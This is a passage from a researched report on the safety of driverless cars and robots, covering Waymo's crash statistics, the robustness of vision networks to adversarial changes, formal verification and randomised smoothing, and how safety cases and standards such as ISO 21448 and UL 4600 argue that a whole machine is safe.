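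With two fatal crashes, we can be 94% confident that Waymo's rate is below that benchmark. Reaching 95% would take about 286 million miles, which Waymo would have passed in July at its recent pace. However, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes another death, in Dallas in August. A third fatal crash raises the requirement to about 352 million miles. The human rate also includes motorcycles, which are far deadlier per mile than cars, so it probably makes Waymo look safer by comparison.

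In all three crashes, as reported, another vehicle or rider started the chain of events. Reducing Waymo's count to zero for that reason would be fair only if blameless human drivers were also excluded from the benchmark, and many of the human drivers among the 4,895 were blameless.

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. It points instead to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In those simulations, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

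Measuring the death rate precisely would take much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the 2013 death rate. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would need more than 40 years to drive 8.8 billion miles.

### Why a low average can hide absurd errors

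Suppose Waymo's cars misread a stop sign once every 100,000 miles, and one in 100 of these errors caused a crash that injured someone. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would have misread about 2,700 signs and had 27 injury crashes as a result. Even if all 27 were added to the crashes Waymo reports, the reduction would fall only from 82% to just under 80%. These rates are invented, but they show that absurd errors could injure people with little effect on the overall reduction.

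The average crash rate of driverless fleets is low partly for reasons unrelated to recognition. Kalra and Paddock cite figures linking alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes, distraction to 10% and fatigue to 2.5%. A machine avoids crashes from these causes even if it recognizes objects no better than a person, so it can crash less often overall despite making some strange errors that a person would not.

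Crash rates also depend on everything that can keep an error from causing an injury. For Waymo, this includes lidar, maps and remote staff, as well as other drivers who brake in time. A low crash rate is good evidence that these work together, but much weaker evidence that the networks seldom make mistakes. One of the rear-end crashes that Understanding AI reviewed happened after a Waymo stopped because it had detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed.

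Many errors do not appear in crash figures. The school-bus violations did not add to the injury rate, and the figures also omit cases in which a car blocks an ambulance. According to Hawkins (2026), some safety advocates complain that the company's data are incomplete.

*Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* argues that a fleet should avoid reckless driving even if it is "good (or lucky) enough" to cause few crashes. In an online discussion, Koopman went further and called the net statistical comparison with humans invalid. He expects the public to judge robotaxis one incident at a time, though he doesn't say this is the best approach on purely utilitarian grounds.

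Dangerous violations need a count of their own, since a near miss with a child is a warning even if the average crash rate is low. But the average matters too. If Waymo's estimate is even roughly correct, several hundred crashes that would have hurt someone did not happen. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) sides with the developers, arguing that people's belief in their own driving is slowing down a technology that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. That number assumes a rollout far beyond the places where anyone has measured the benefit, but delay would still leave some people hurt in crashes that the technology could have prevented.

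### Faults that a whole fleet shares

The calculations above treat crashes as independent events. This is nearly true for human drivers, because one person's lapse doesn't make thousands of others lapse at once. But driverless cars run the same software, so one fault can affect all of them. *Robotaxi Open Letter*, a 2025 appeal from a drivers' union, mentions that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars over software that had led to collisions with road barriers.

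A fault that appeared on average once in a billion miles of fleet driving and then caused 1,000 injury crashes in a day would add one injury crash per million miles in the long run, more than Waymo's entire current rate. Yet a fleet with this fault would have a 76% chance of driving 271.3 million miles without encountering it. No disaster on this scale has happened, but there has been a milder failure. Understanding AI reports that in early April 2026, cars run by the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and that several crashes seem to have followed.

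Software updates weaken the evidence in a similar way. Waymo pools the miles driven by every software version because smaller samples would give less certain results. The pooled results measure the service's record so far, but they can't establish how safe the newest version is. A new version can reach most of the fleet at once, as the update behind the school-bus violations did.

If each new version were judged only on its own record, it would have to drive 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it beats the rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, that would take about eight months. Waymo says it tests every version before release and uses a safety case to decide whether it is ready, with the crash record as a later check.

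The long-term record is still reassuring. In an earlier comparison that ended in October 2023, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 2.80, an 85% reduction. Waymo's rate has since risen to 0.67, but the earlier rate was based on about three crashes, and the benchmark has risen too. The reduction has stayed above 80% while mileage has grown 38-fold and the software has changed many times.

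### New cities and deliberate attacks

Results from one city may not hold in another. Atlanta is the best test so far because its road layouts and traffic patterns are different. Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes there over 5.4 million miles in an earlier update, and 87% fewer in its September figures. But the published comparison covers only five areas, while Waymo was offering rides in 14 cities by September. None of the five gets much snow, so the figures provide almost no evidence about driving in snow, one of the most obvious kinds of distribution shift.

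Crash statistics contain little about attacks. Only one of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed looked deliberate. In that crash, an SUV cut in front of a Waymo and reversed into it twice. The review describes no altered signs or projected images, which suggests that such attacks are rare but is not evidence that they would fail.

### What other operators disclose

These results apply only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the institute could not calculate a crash rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in usable form. The table compares the publicly available data.

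| Operator | Driverless mileage | Accounts of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | By area, updated regularly | Filed with NHTSA, plus a list of the crashes it counted |
| Zoox, May Mobility | Little or none | Filed with NHTSA |
| Tesla | Little or none | Filed with NHTSA, with the narrative redacted |
| Apollo Go | Company total only | No public crash data |

In 2023, driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed, were in 38 police-reportable crashes, compared with 16 for Waymo's. Without knowing how far each fleet drove, we can't tell whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous or just drove more.

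Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none between August and mid-March. Critics have still tried to estimate its overall crash rate. DSHR's Blog's *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026) cites a claim by the journalist Fred Lambert that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin crashed four times as often as human drivers, despite having safety monitors on board. Lambert may be right, but outsiders can't tell which of Tesla's crashes are too minor for a fair comparison, because the company hides what happened in them. The institute discarded 78% of the crashes it examined for being too minor.

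The Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go said in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. Fleets this large could provide valuable evidence, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and the Berkeley researcher Steven Shladover told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about automated cars crashing.

In an April letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every US operator to report its mileage each month by location, and to forbid companies from redacting whole narratives. The institute also wants the database to distinguish staff who steer a car remotely from staff who only advise it. Without that distinction, a researcher can't tell from the data whether a person or the software was driving when a car crashed.

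## Training and proving networks to resist small changes

Crash statistics contain little about deliberate attacks, but engineers can attack a network themselves while training it. For some networks, they can also prove that no change to the input below a certain size alters the output.

### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training adds a step to ordinary training. For each example, the program first looks for the allowed change that makes the network's error as large as possible, and then trains the network on the altered example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this contest as a single formula:

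min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, *θ* the network's weights and *L* the error. *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel value by up to eight brightness steps, and *δ* is one of them. The attacker picks *δ* to maximise the error, and the trainer picks *θ* to make that maximum error as small as possible.

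If the error stayed close to zero even for the worst change, no allowed attack could fool the network. But nobody can calculate the worst change for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. Their program repeatedly took small steps in a direction that raised the error, and returned to the nearest allowed change whenever a step went too far. They restarted this search from 100,000 random points around several pictures, and for each picture the searches reached errors of about the same size. This suggests that similar attacks would do little better, but it doesn't rule out a rare change that is much worse.

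Each step of the search takes roughly as much computing as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step search multiplies the computing needed for training by about eleven. Mądry and colleagues found that a network must be considerably larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary pictures.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

Their best network in 2017 classified 46% of attacked pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Results have improved a good deal since. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 defended networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench and compared nearly all of them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The table shows the network with the highest accuracy under attack on each test, and the average loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures across all the defended networks.

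| Test pictures | Largest change per value | Best network, ordinary pictures | Best network, under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 steps | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 steps | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 steps | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

These networks still topped the leaderboard when Bunzel analysed it in 2026, but its newest entry was from 2024, so later methods may do better. Even the best ImageNet network got 38 of every 100 pictures wrong after attacks that changed them by only four brightness steps.

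The loss of ordinary accuracy matters even for a car that nobody attacks. On ImageNet, the defended networks misclassified an average of 27% of ordinary pictures, compared with 18% for their undefended counterparts. The defended networks classified an average of 47% of attacked pictures correctly. If the undefended networks got every attacked picture wrong, the defended ones would make fewer mistakes overall only when attackers altered more than about 15% of all pictures. This comparison counts every mistake equally, but an attacker would choose the pictures where a mistake does the most harm.

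The loss may be avoidable. One defended ImageNet network did 0.39 points better than its ordinary counterpart, although for many designs Bunzel used figures from ordinary networks trained with an older recipe.

### Why many defences failed

Researchers have proposed many other defences, but stronger attacks, including some designed with knowledge of how the defences worked, later broke many that had passed their tests. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a test usually shows only that one particular attack found no harmful change.

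A defence can block the attacker's search without fixing the network. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the picture reaches the network. Most tiny changes then have no effect on the output, so the search finds no direction in which the error rises. But the network itself is still as fragile as before, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate a direction for the network alone, then make the changes large enough to survive the rounding.

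*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist that Nicholas Carlini and others published in 2019 to prevent such mistakes. Testers should adapt their attacks to the defence, use several kinds of attack, and check that each search has run long enough. The leaderboard's standard test, AutoAttack, automates part of this by running four attacks, one of which uses only the network's outputs. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended networks and found that earlier tests had often overstated accuracy under attack by more than ten percentage points.

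AutoAttack always runs the same four attacks, so an attacker who studies a new defence may fool the network more often. The percentages in the table are therefore upper limits on how well those networks would resist the best possible attack.

Training against one kind of change may also give little protection against another. *Auto-ART* describes a test of 16 defended networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy fell below that of random guessing. The robot arm that Zhang's team retrained to ignore printed patches may likewise have little protection against other kinds of change.

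### Proof by splitting into cases

Formal verification aims to prove that a set of inputs contains no harmful ones. An engineer specifies the set and a property that the network's output must have. A program called a verifier then proves that every input in the set gives an output with that property, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

In many networks, each unit outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. For any given choice of which units output zero, the verifier only has to solve a set of linear equations and inequalities. But 300 units allow 2^300 such choices, or about 2 × 10^90, far too many to check one by one.

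A tiny network shows how a verifier can prove a property for infinitely many inputs without testing each one. Suppose the input *x* lies between −1 and 1. One unit calculates max(0, *x*), another calculates max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so a first estimate puts the output at no more than 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The verifier then considers two cases. If *x* is positive or zero, the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. These cases cover every possible input, so the property is proved.

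Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best verifiers now work in much this way, calculating limits on each unit's value and splitting a case only where those limits are too loose.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The best-known networks to undergo formal verification come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which worried developers because certified aircraft computers have limited memory. They trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and together these take up less than 3 megabytes.

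Each network has 300 units and takes in five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but it could still give a wrong answer between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore checked ten properties with a verifier they had written. Two proofs showed that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. Together, these proofs took about 11 hours of computing.

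The verifier also found a real fault in one network. When the two aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network was supposed to advise either "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn. For one input, its advice differed from the original table's, and the team said that retraining would address this. The verifier ran out of time on one other property, and on yet another for four networks.

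Verifiers have since become much faster. In the 2025 competition, three of them settled all 186 combinations of network and property that the organisers posed, within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

### How large a network can be

The table shows results for the winner of the 2025 competition, a verifier called α,β-CROWN, on networks of very different sizes.

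| Network | Weights | Inputs covered | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | Ranges of five measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 and 76,000 | Changes of one brightness step per value | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Three traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Changes of 1 to 15 steps per value | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and the whole picture | 17 | 1 | 0 |

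The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier settled every problem for the largest network, but some of those problems allowed changes to only one pixel. It left more than a third of the problems for the transformers undecided, partly because its developers, who had proposed them, had removed the easiest cases. For the traffic sign classifiers, it could find changes that caused errors but could not prove any picture safe. One of these classifiers labelled 96% of ordinary German signs correctly, yet the verifier could not prove that any of the tested pictures was safe from even the smallest change.

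*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) again lists VGG-16 as the largest network. OpenVLA, the robot model in the patch experiments, has about 50 times as many weights. Progress may speed up, since the verifier that came second in 2026 was written in two months with an AI coding tool.

A verifier can also be wrong. The 2025 competition included a set of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, and one verifier marked 12 of them as proved while another marked 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found that, because of rounding, the same input could break a property on one computer but not on another, so a proof about a network's exact mathematics may not quite hold when the network runs on a car's chip.

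### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without examining the network's units, so it works for networks of any size. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, has the network classify them all, and takes the most common label as the answer. A small deliberate change to the picture has little effect because the noise is much larger.

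Cohen and colleagues proved how large a change this method can withstand. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*A the probability of the most common label and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. The answer can't change as long as the attacker stays within a distance

*R* = (*σ* ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the network labels 99% of the noisy copies "stop sign" and 1% "speed limit", the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

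The proof assumes the worst network that could have produced those percentages. With two labels, that network has a straight border between them, at right angles to the attacker's change. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the border must be 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the picture, a distance of 1.16. The attacker has to move the picture at least that far before half of the copies fall on the wrong side.

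The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their values. In a 224 by 224 pixel picture, a sticker that changes 5% of the 150,528 values by 0.5 produces a distance of √(7,526 × 0.25), or about 43. The guarantee of 1.16 covers changes of that size to only five values, which is less than two pixels. Extending it to the sticker would take noise almost 19 times as large as the whole brightness range, which would make any sign unrecognisable.

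Accuracy falls sharply when the guarantee must cover even short distances. On ImageNet, one of Cohen's smoothed networks classified 57% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 37% both correctly and with a guarantee out to a distance of 1.0. Another network, which used more noise, had a guarantee out to 3.0 for 12% of pictures, but its ordinary accuracy was only 44%.

The guarantee also depends on a sample of noisy copies, so it holds only with high probability. Showing with 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of all possible copies would get the same label takes about 690 sampled copies, all of which must get that label. A car that did this for 30 camera frames a second would have to run its network more than 20,000 times a second.

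*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that this kind of noise protects equally in every direction. Researchers have also developed versions that protect regions of other shapes, which can suit some attacks better, but somebody still has to choose the region.

### Nobody can define every picture of a stop sign

To prove that a car recognises a stop sign in every picture that contains one, its maker would have to define that set of pictures mathematically, including pictures of signs that are faded, tilted, half covered in snow or lit from behind. Nobody knows how to write such a definition. If one existed, a program could use it to recognise stop signs without a neural network.

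Researchers therefore prove results about sets they can define, such as all pictures within a certain distance of a given photograph. These sets leave out ordinary changes. Brightening every value in a picture by one step out of 255 moves it a distance of 1.52, which is beyond the guarantee of 1.16. Another set of problems in the 2025 competition concerned a camera that moves slightly in a room. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems, but they involved movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The camera turns that confused robot arms in Fei's tests were at least 8,000 times that angle.

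A guarantee of this kind also doesn't make the label correct. A program can apply smoothing to each frame as it arrives, and so prove that all similar pictures would get the same label. But if the network labels a stickered stop sign "Speed Limit 45", the proof shows only that similar pictures would get the same wrong label.

Even when a network has just five well-defined inputs, engineers can specify the wrong property to verify. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Their verifier found counterexamples in 35 networks. The team later decided this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice.

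### What engineers can prove instead

One option is to prove properties of the controller instead of the vision system. A controller's inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can state exactly which combinations are dangerous. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 68 of 80 stability properties for a network that controls a simulated drone, and found counterexamples for the other 12.

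Such a proof can also allow for inaccurate measurements. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop. If its distance estimate is never wrong by more than 5 metres, a controller that starts braking at an estimated 34 metres will always stop in time. But this margin doesn't help if the detector misses a pedestrian altogether, and engineers have to establish the 5-metre limit by some other means.

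Another approach replaces the camera with a network that generates pictures. In one set of competition problems, the generator draws a vehicle at a given distance, using four more numbers to vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier can treat both as a single network with five inputs and check whether the estimate is always close to the true distance. Three verifiers settled all 21 problems, with 9 proofs and 12 counterexamples. These proofs cover much more varied pictures than proofs about small pixel changes do, but only pictures the generator can draw, so they don't apply to a vehicle with flashing emergency lights if the generator never draws one.

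Guarantees against patches are the closest match to the sticker attacks. They assume a limit on how much of the picture the attacker can cover, but not on what the patch looks like. Suppose a program classifies 224 narrow strips of a picture separately, and each result counts as one vote. Each strip is 20 columns wide and starts at a different column, with strips at the right edge continuing from the left. A patch 40 columns wide can touch at most 59 strips. If "stop sign" wins by 180 votes to 44, switching 59 votes would still leave it ahead by 121 to 103, so the patch can't change the answer, whatever is printed on it.

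Because the network never uses the whole sign at once, it is more likely to make ordinary mistakes. The guarantee also depends on the number of patches. Two of these patches, placed far apart, could touch 118 strips and reverse the result. Eykholt's team used two stickers to hide a stop sign from YOLO. A poster over the entire sign would leave the program with no genuine part of the sign to vote on.

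## What assurance of the whole machine would require

Nobody can prove that a network will recognise every stop sign, so the engineers of a car or robot have to assume that it will sometimes be wrong. They have to design the rest of the machine to handle those errors, and convince other people that the design works.

### A requirement for the car, not the network

Not every adversarial example would lead a self-driving car to do harm. For this reason, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, argued that researchers should judge a network's errors against a requirement for the whole system. Engineers can write such a requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. If *d* is the distance in metres from the car to the stop line and *v* is the car's speed, a simple requirement for a stop sign is:

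(*d* > 0) U[0, 30] (*v* = 0 and *d* < 3)

The U stands for "until". The car must stay behind the line until it has stopped less than three metres from it, and it must stop there within 30 seconds. A real requirement would also have to allow for a queue at the junction.

The formula doesn't mention labels, so a car that misreads the sign still meets the requirement if its map makes it stop. Reading the sign correctly isn't enough if the car then rolls over the line. A program can check the formula automatically in a simulator because it has the line's position, but on a real road somebody has to survey the line first.

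### Two channels with a shared cause

Suppose a car can learn about a stop sign from its camera or its map, and each misses one sign in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both will miss one sign in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses come from a cause that affects both. That cause alone makes both channels miss one sign in 10,000. The other misses coincide less than once in a million signs, so they add almost nothing. The car misses signs about 100 times as often as in the first calculation. A third channel wouldn't help if the same cause disabled it too.

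A car's map can repeat its detector's mistakes if the company builds the map by running that detector on camera recordings of earlier drives. If the detector missed a sign on those drives because a hedge half-covered it, the map would lack the sign too. Snow can cover a camera and a lidar at the same time, and two networks can learn the same mistake from the same wrongly labelled pictures.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one sign in a million is missed by both the camera and the map, engineers would need to test about three million signs without finding one that both missed. They can detect a shared cause much sooner by checking only the signs the camera missed. Among 1,000 of these, the map should lack about one if the misses are independent, but about 100 if a tenth of them have a cause that also affects the map. This check requires a separate survey of where the signs are.

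The car also needs a rule for when its channels disagree. Suppose each channel also reports a stop sign that isn't there at one junction in 1,000. A car that stops when either channel reports a sign will make about two false stops per 1,000 junctions. If it stops only when both agree, false stops become very rare, but it misses about two real signs in 1,000. Sign memory involves a similar trade-off.

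### A checker that can overrule the planner

A separate program can check every path that a learned planner proposes, as in Waymo's cars. A simple checker might brake whenever the path breaks a rule about stopping distance. If a car is travelling at speed *v*, and its brakes act after *t* seconds and slow it at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*) to stop. At 14 metres per second (50 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the stopping distance is 7 + 14 = 21 metres. The checker would brake before an obstacle in the car's lane came closer than that.

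This rule has only a few inputs, so engineers can prove properties of it that they can't prove of a camera network. It also doesn't need a label, so the changing labels in Tempe would not have affected it. But the checker would still have had to predict that Elaine Herzberg was walking into the car's lane.

The rule offers less protection when the car misses a stop sign, because the lane beyond the sign may be empty. The checker can brake for a crossing van that the sensors detect, but not for one hidden behind a building. An extra rule could make the car slow down at any junction where it can't see the crossing traffic, regardless of the signs.

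A checker also protects only against the dangers its rules cover. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault behind its school-bus recall, so a rule against hitting things probably wouldn't have stopped those cars. And engineers have to decide in advance which program takes priority when two conflict. Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking partly because the brakes couldn't prioritise between commands from two systems.

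### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

A car can fall back on a safer behaviour only if it detects that it needs to. It cannot rely on low confidence scores as a warning, because networks often assign high confidence to images unlike any in their training set, as Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) explain in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks.

Engineers can train a second network to compress and rebuild the training pictures. If it rebuilds a new picture badly, the picture is probably unfamiliar. They can also train the main network to give low confidence on unfamiliar pictures. Houben and colleagues found that researchers had mostly tried such methods on classifiers and had not studied them extensively on the detectors that cars need.

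Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes and 1% of familiar ones. In a million scenes, it raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A car that stopped for every alarm would itself be a hazard, so slowing down is a more sensible response.

Poor visibility is a simpler case, but systems may fail to notice that too. NHTSA is investigating whether this happens with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, concerns a potential failure to detect poor visibility that degrades FSD's performance and to warn the driver in time. The investigation hasn't established a defect.

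### Limits on speed and force

A lower speed reduces the harm from errors that nothing in the machine detects. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 5 metres from 30 km/h. At the lower speed, the network also gets more pictures of a sign before the car reaches it.

The energy of a moving robot arm also rises with the square of its speed. If the moving part weighs 10 kilograms, it carries 5 joules at one metre per second but only 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. The motor controller can enforce a limit on speed or force whatever movement the network commands. Such a limit slows every task, which gives the owner a reason to raise it. It also has to withstand tampering, since Darknavy's experts operated a robot's motors directly.

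### When stopping is the wrong response

Most driverless systems stop as a fallback. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets the EU's technical rules for fully automated vehicles, calls this a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car should brake to a standstill in the safest possible place, normally at no more than 4 m/s². At that limit, stopping from 50 km/h takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres.

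The safest place may be much farther away than that. A car that stops on a railway crossing or in a freeway lane creates a new danger, as the Waymo near the Golden Gate Bridge did. To reach a better place, the car needs enough working sensors, computing power and steering to keep driving for a while after something has failed.

Under the EU regulation, a stopped car may move off again only after its own checks or an operator has confirmed that the problem is gone. This is sensible for one car but could cause long delays across a fleet. If a shared fault stops 1,000 cars at once and 20 remote workers each take three minutes per car, the last car will wait two and a half hours and could block an ambulance during that time.

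Stopping can be dangerous for robots as well. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power to protect someone nearby can make it fall on them.

### A safety case for stopping at stop signs

All these measures need to fit into one argument, called a safety case, that somebody else can examine. It starts with a claim, divides it into subclaims and gives evidence for each. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are facts that would make a subclaim false or its evidence worthless.

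The claim "the vehicle stops at stop signs" is too vague to test. A testable claim would specify the vehicle, software version, area and weather, and set a limit, such as no more than one missed stop per million signs. The table shows how a company might support such a claim.

| Subclaim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives only in the conditions covered by the tests | Logs of weather, light and location | A drive in snow that the car didn't notice |
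| The camera network finds the sign in time to brake | Approaches to signs left out of training, sorted by distance, light and damage | Many signs detected only in the last 10 metres |
| The map lists the permanent signs | An independent survey of junctions | Junctions changed since the survey |
| The camera and the map rarely fail together | Map checks at signs the camera missed | A map made with the car's own detector |
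| The planner stops for every sign it receives | Simulations and track tests, including advice from remote staff | Another rule that takes priority, or a wrong answer from a worker |
| The brakes respond | Tests with deliberately broken parts | One power supply for both brake circuits |
| Altered signs don't cause a missed stop | Attacks that an outside team designs for this car | A printed pattern that works for the whole approach |

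Dividing the claim can expose a weakness that is hard to see in the average. Suppose the camera and the map each miss one permanent sign in 1,000, independently. Together they miss one in a million, which just meets the limit. But the map doesn't list temporary signs, so the car relies on the camera alone and misses one in 1,000 of them. If one stop sign in 200 is temporary, temporary signs cause five missed stops per million signs, five times the limit. The company would have to improve the camera network or keep its cars away from roadworks until it had another way to learn about new signs.

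Testing the whole claim directly would require passing about three million stop signs without a missed stop. A large fleet passing 500,000 signs a day would need six days, while a test fleet passing 5,000 a day would need 600. Before launch, a company will therefore probably have to multiply the failure rates of separate parts, and if it wrongly assumes that the parts fail independently, the result could be far too low.

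The company can't honestly give a rate for the attacks in the last row of the table, because an attacker chooses when and where to strike. It can state which alterations its car withstood, who designed them and how much that team knew about the network. Mathematical guarantees can add evidence, but only for the alterations they cover.

### How road data and updates reopen the case

Once cars are in service, every missed stop may reveal a flaw in the argument that they are safe. If the camera and the map both missed a stop sign, adding the sign to the map fixes that one junction, but the company should also look for a shared cause that affects other junctions.

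The most serious detection failures may be absent from the company's own records, because nothing prompts a car to record that it ignored a sign it never detected. The company can look for these failures by checking how its cars drove at a random sample of surveyed junctions. Complaints from outside the company also help. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) announced an investigation of alleged traffic violations by Teslas using FSD, including whether the system accurately detects traffic signals and signs.

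A software update can invalidate the evidence for some subclaims and leave the rest intact. If engineers retrain the camera network, the survey of the map is still valid, but the old detection tests no longer apply because they were run on the previous network. Engineers can replay recorded approaches through the new network, but 3,000 approaches without a miss support only a claim of less than one miss in 1,000. Updates to other parts of the software matter too, since the fault behind the school-bus recall came from a change to how the cars predicted other road users' intentions.

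The EU regulation requires the car to record which software version was running at each important event, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre. Without that record, investigators could blame one version for an error made by another.

A company writes its own safety case and chooses most of the evidence, so the document can be persuasive even if it relies on a false assumption. Uber's assumption that an operator would be watching the road, for example, might have looked reasonable in a safety case. Independent reviewers are most useful if they can see the raw data and try to prove the case wrong.

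### What the standards ask for

Four standards together cover much of this work for road vehicles. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. A driverless taxi scores low on control because nobody is at the wheel. For hazards with the highest rating, the target for random hardware failures is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation.

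A network that reads a stickered stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" hasn't malfunctioned in this sense, because every part works and the program runs as its engineers built it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases, in which a system has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers have to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, test them, and argue that the risk from undiscovered conditions is acceptably low. The EU regulation draws the same distinction and gives missed detections, fog and shadows as examples.

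ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to machine learning in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the network, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keep checking the network in use. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

UL 4600, a safety standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a complete safety case for an autonomous product. Its main author was Philip Koopman, the critic of driverless crash comparisons. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls that the case has to address. It also requires an independent assessment and measurements in service that can show when an assumption has failed.

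None of the four sets a maximum rate of missed stop signs, so the company has to choose a limit and defend it. This is reasonable given how much vehicles and cities differ, but readers can learn little from a claim of compliance with ISO 21448 until they know which limit the company chose.

Houben and colleagues concluded that most safety methods for neural networks address only one weakness, so a convincing argument that a complex system is safe will often need several.

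### Standards for robots with learned control

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. It requires safety functions such as an emergency stop to work reliably, and it gives guidance on how hard a robot may press or strike a person working beside it. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots. ISO has been developing another standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance.

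A company can meet much of ISO 10218 without showing anything about its neural network. If a certified controller limits the arm's speed and stops it when a person comes near, the movements the network selects matter less. This approach works well in a factory, where engineers can measure the space around the arm, but less well in a kitchen, where hot oil in a pan may be dangerous even if the arm's force is harmless.

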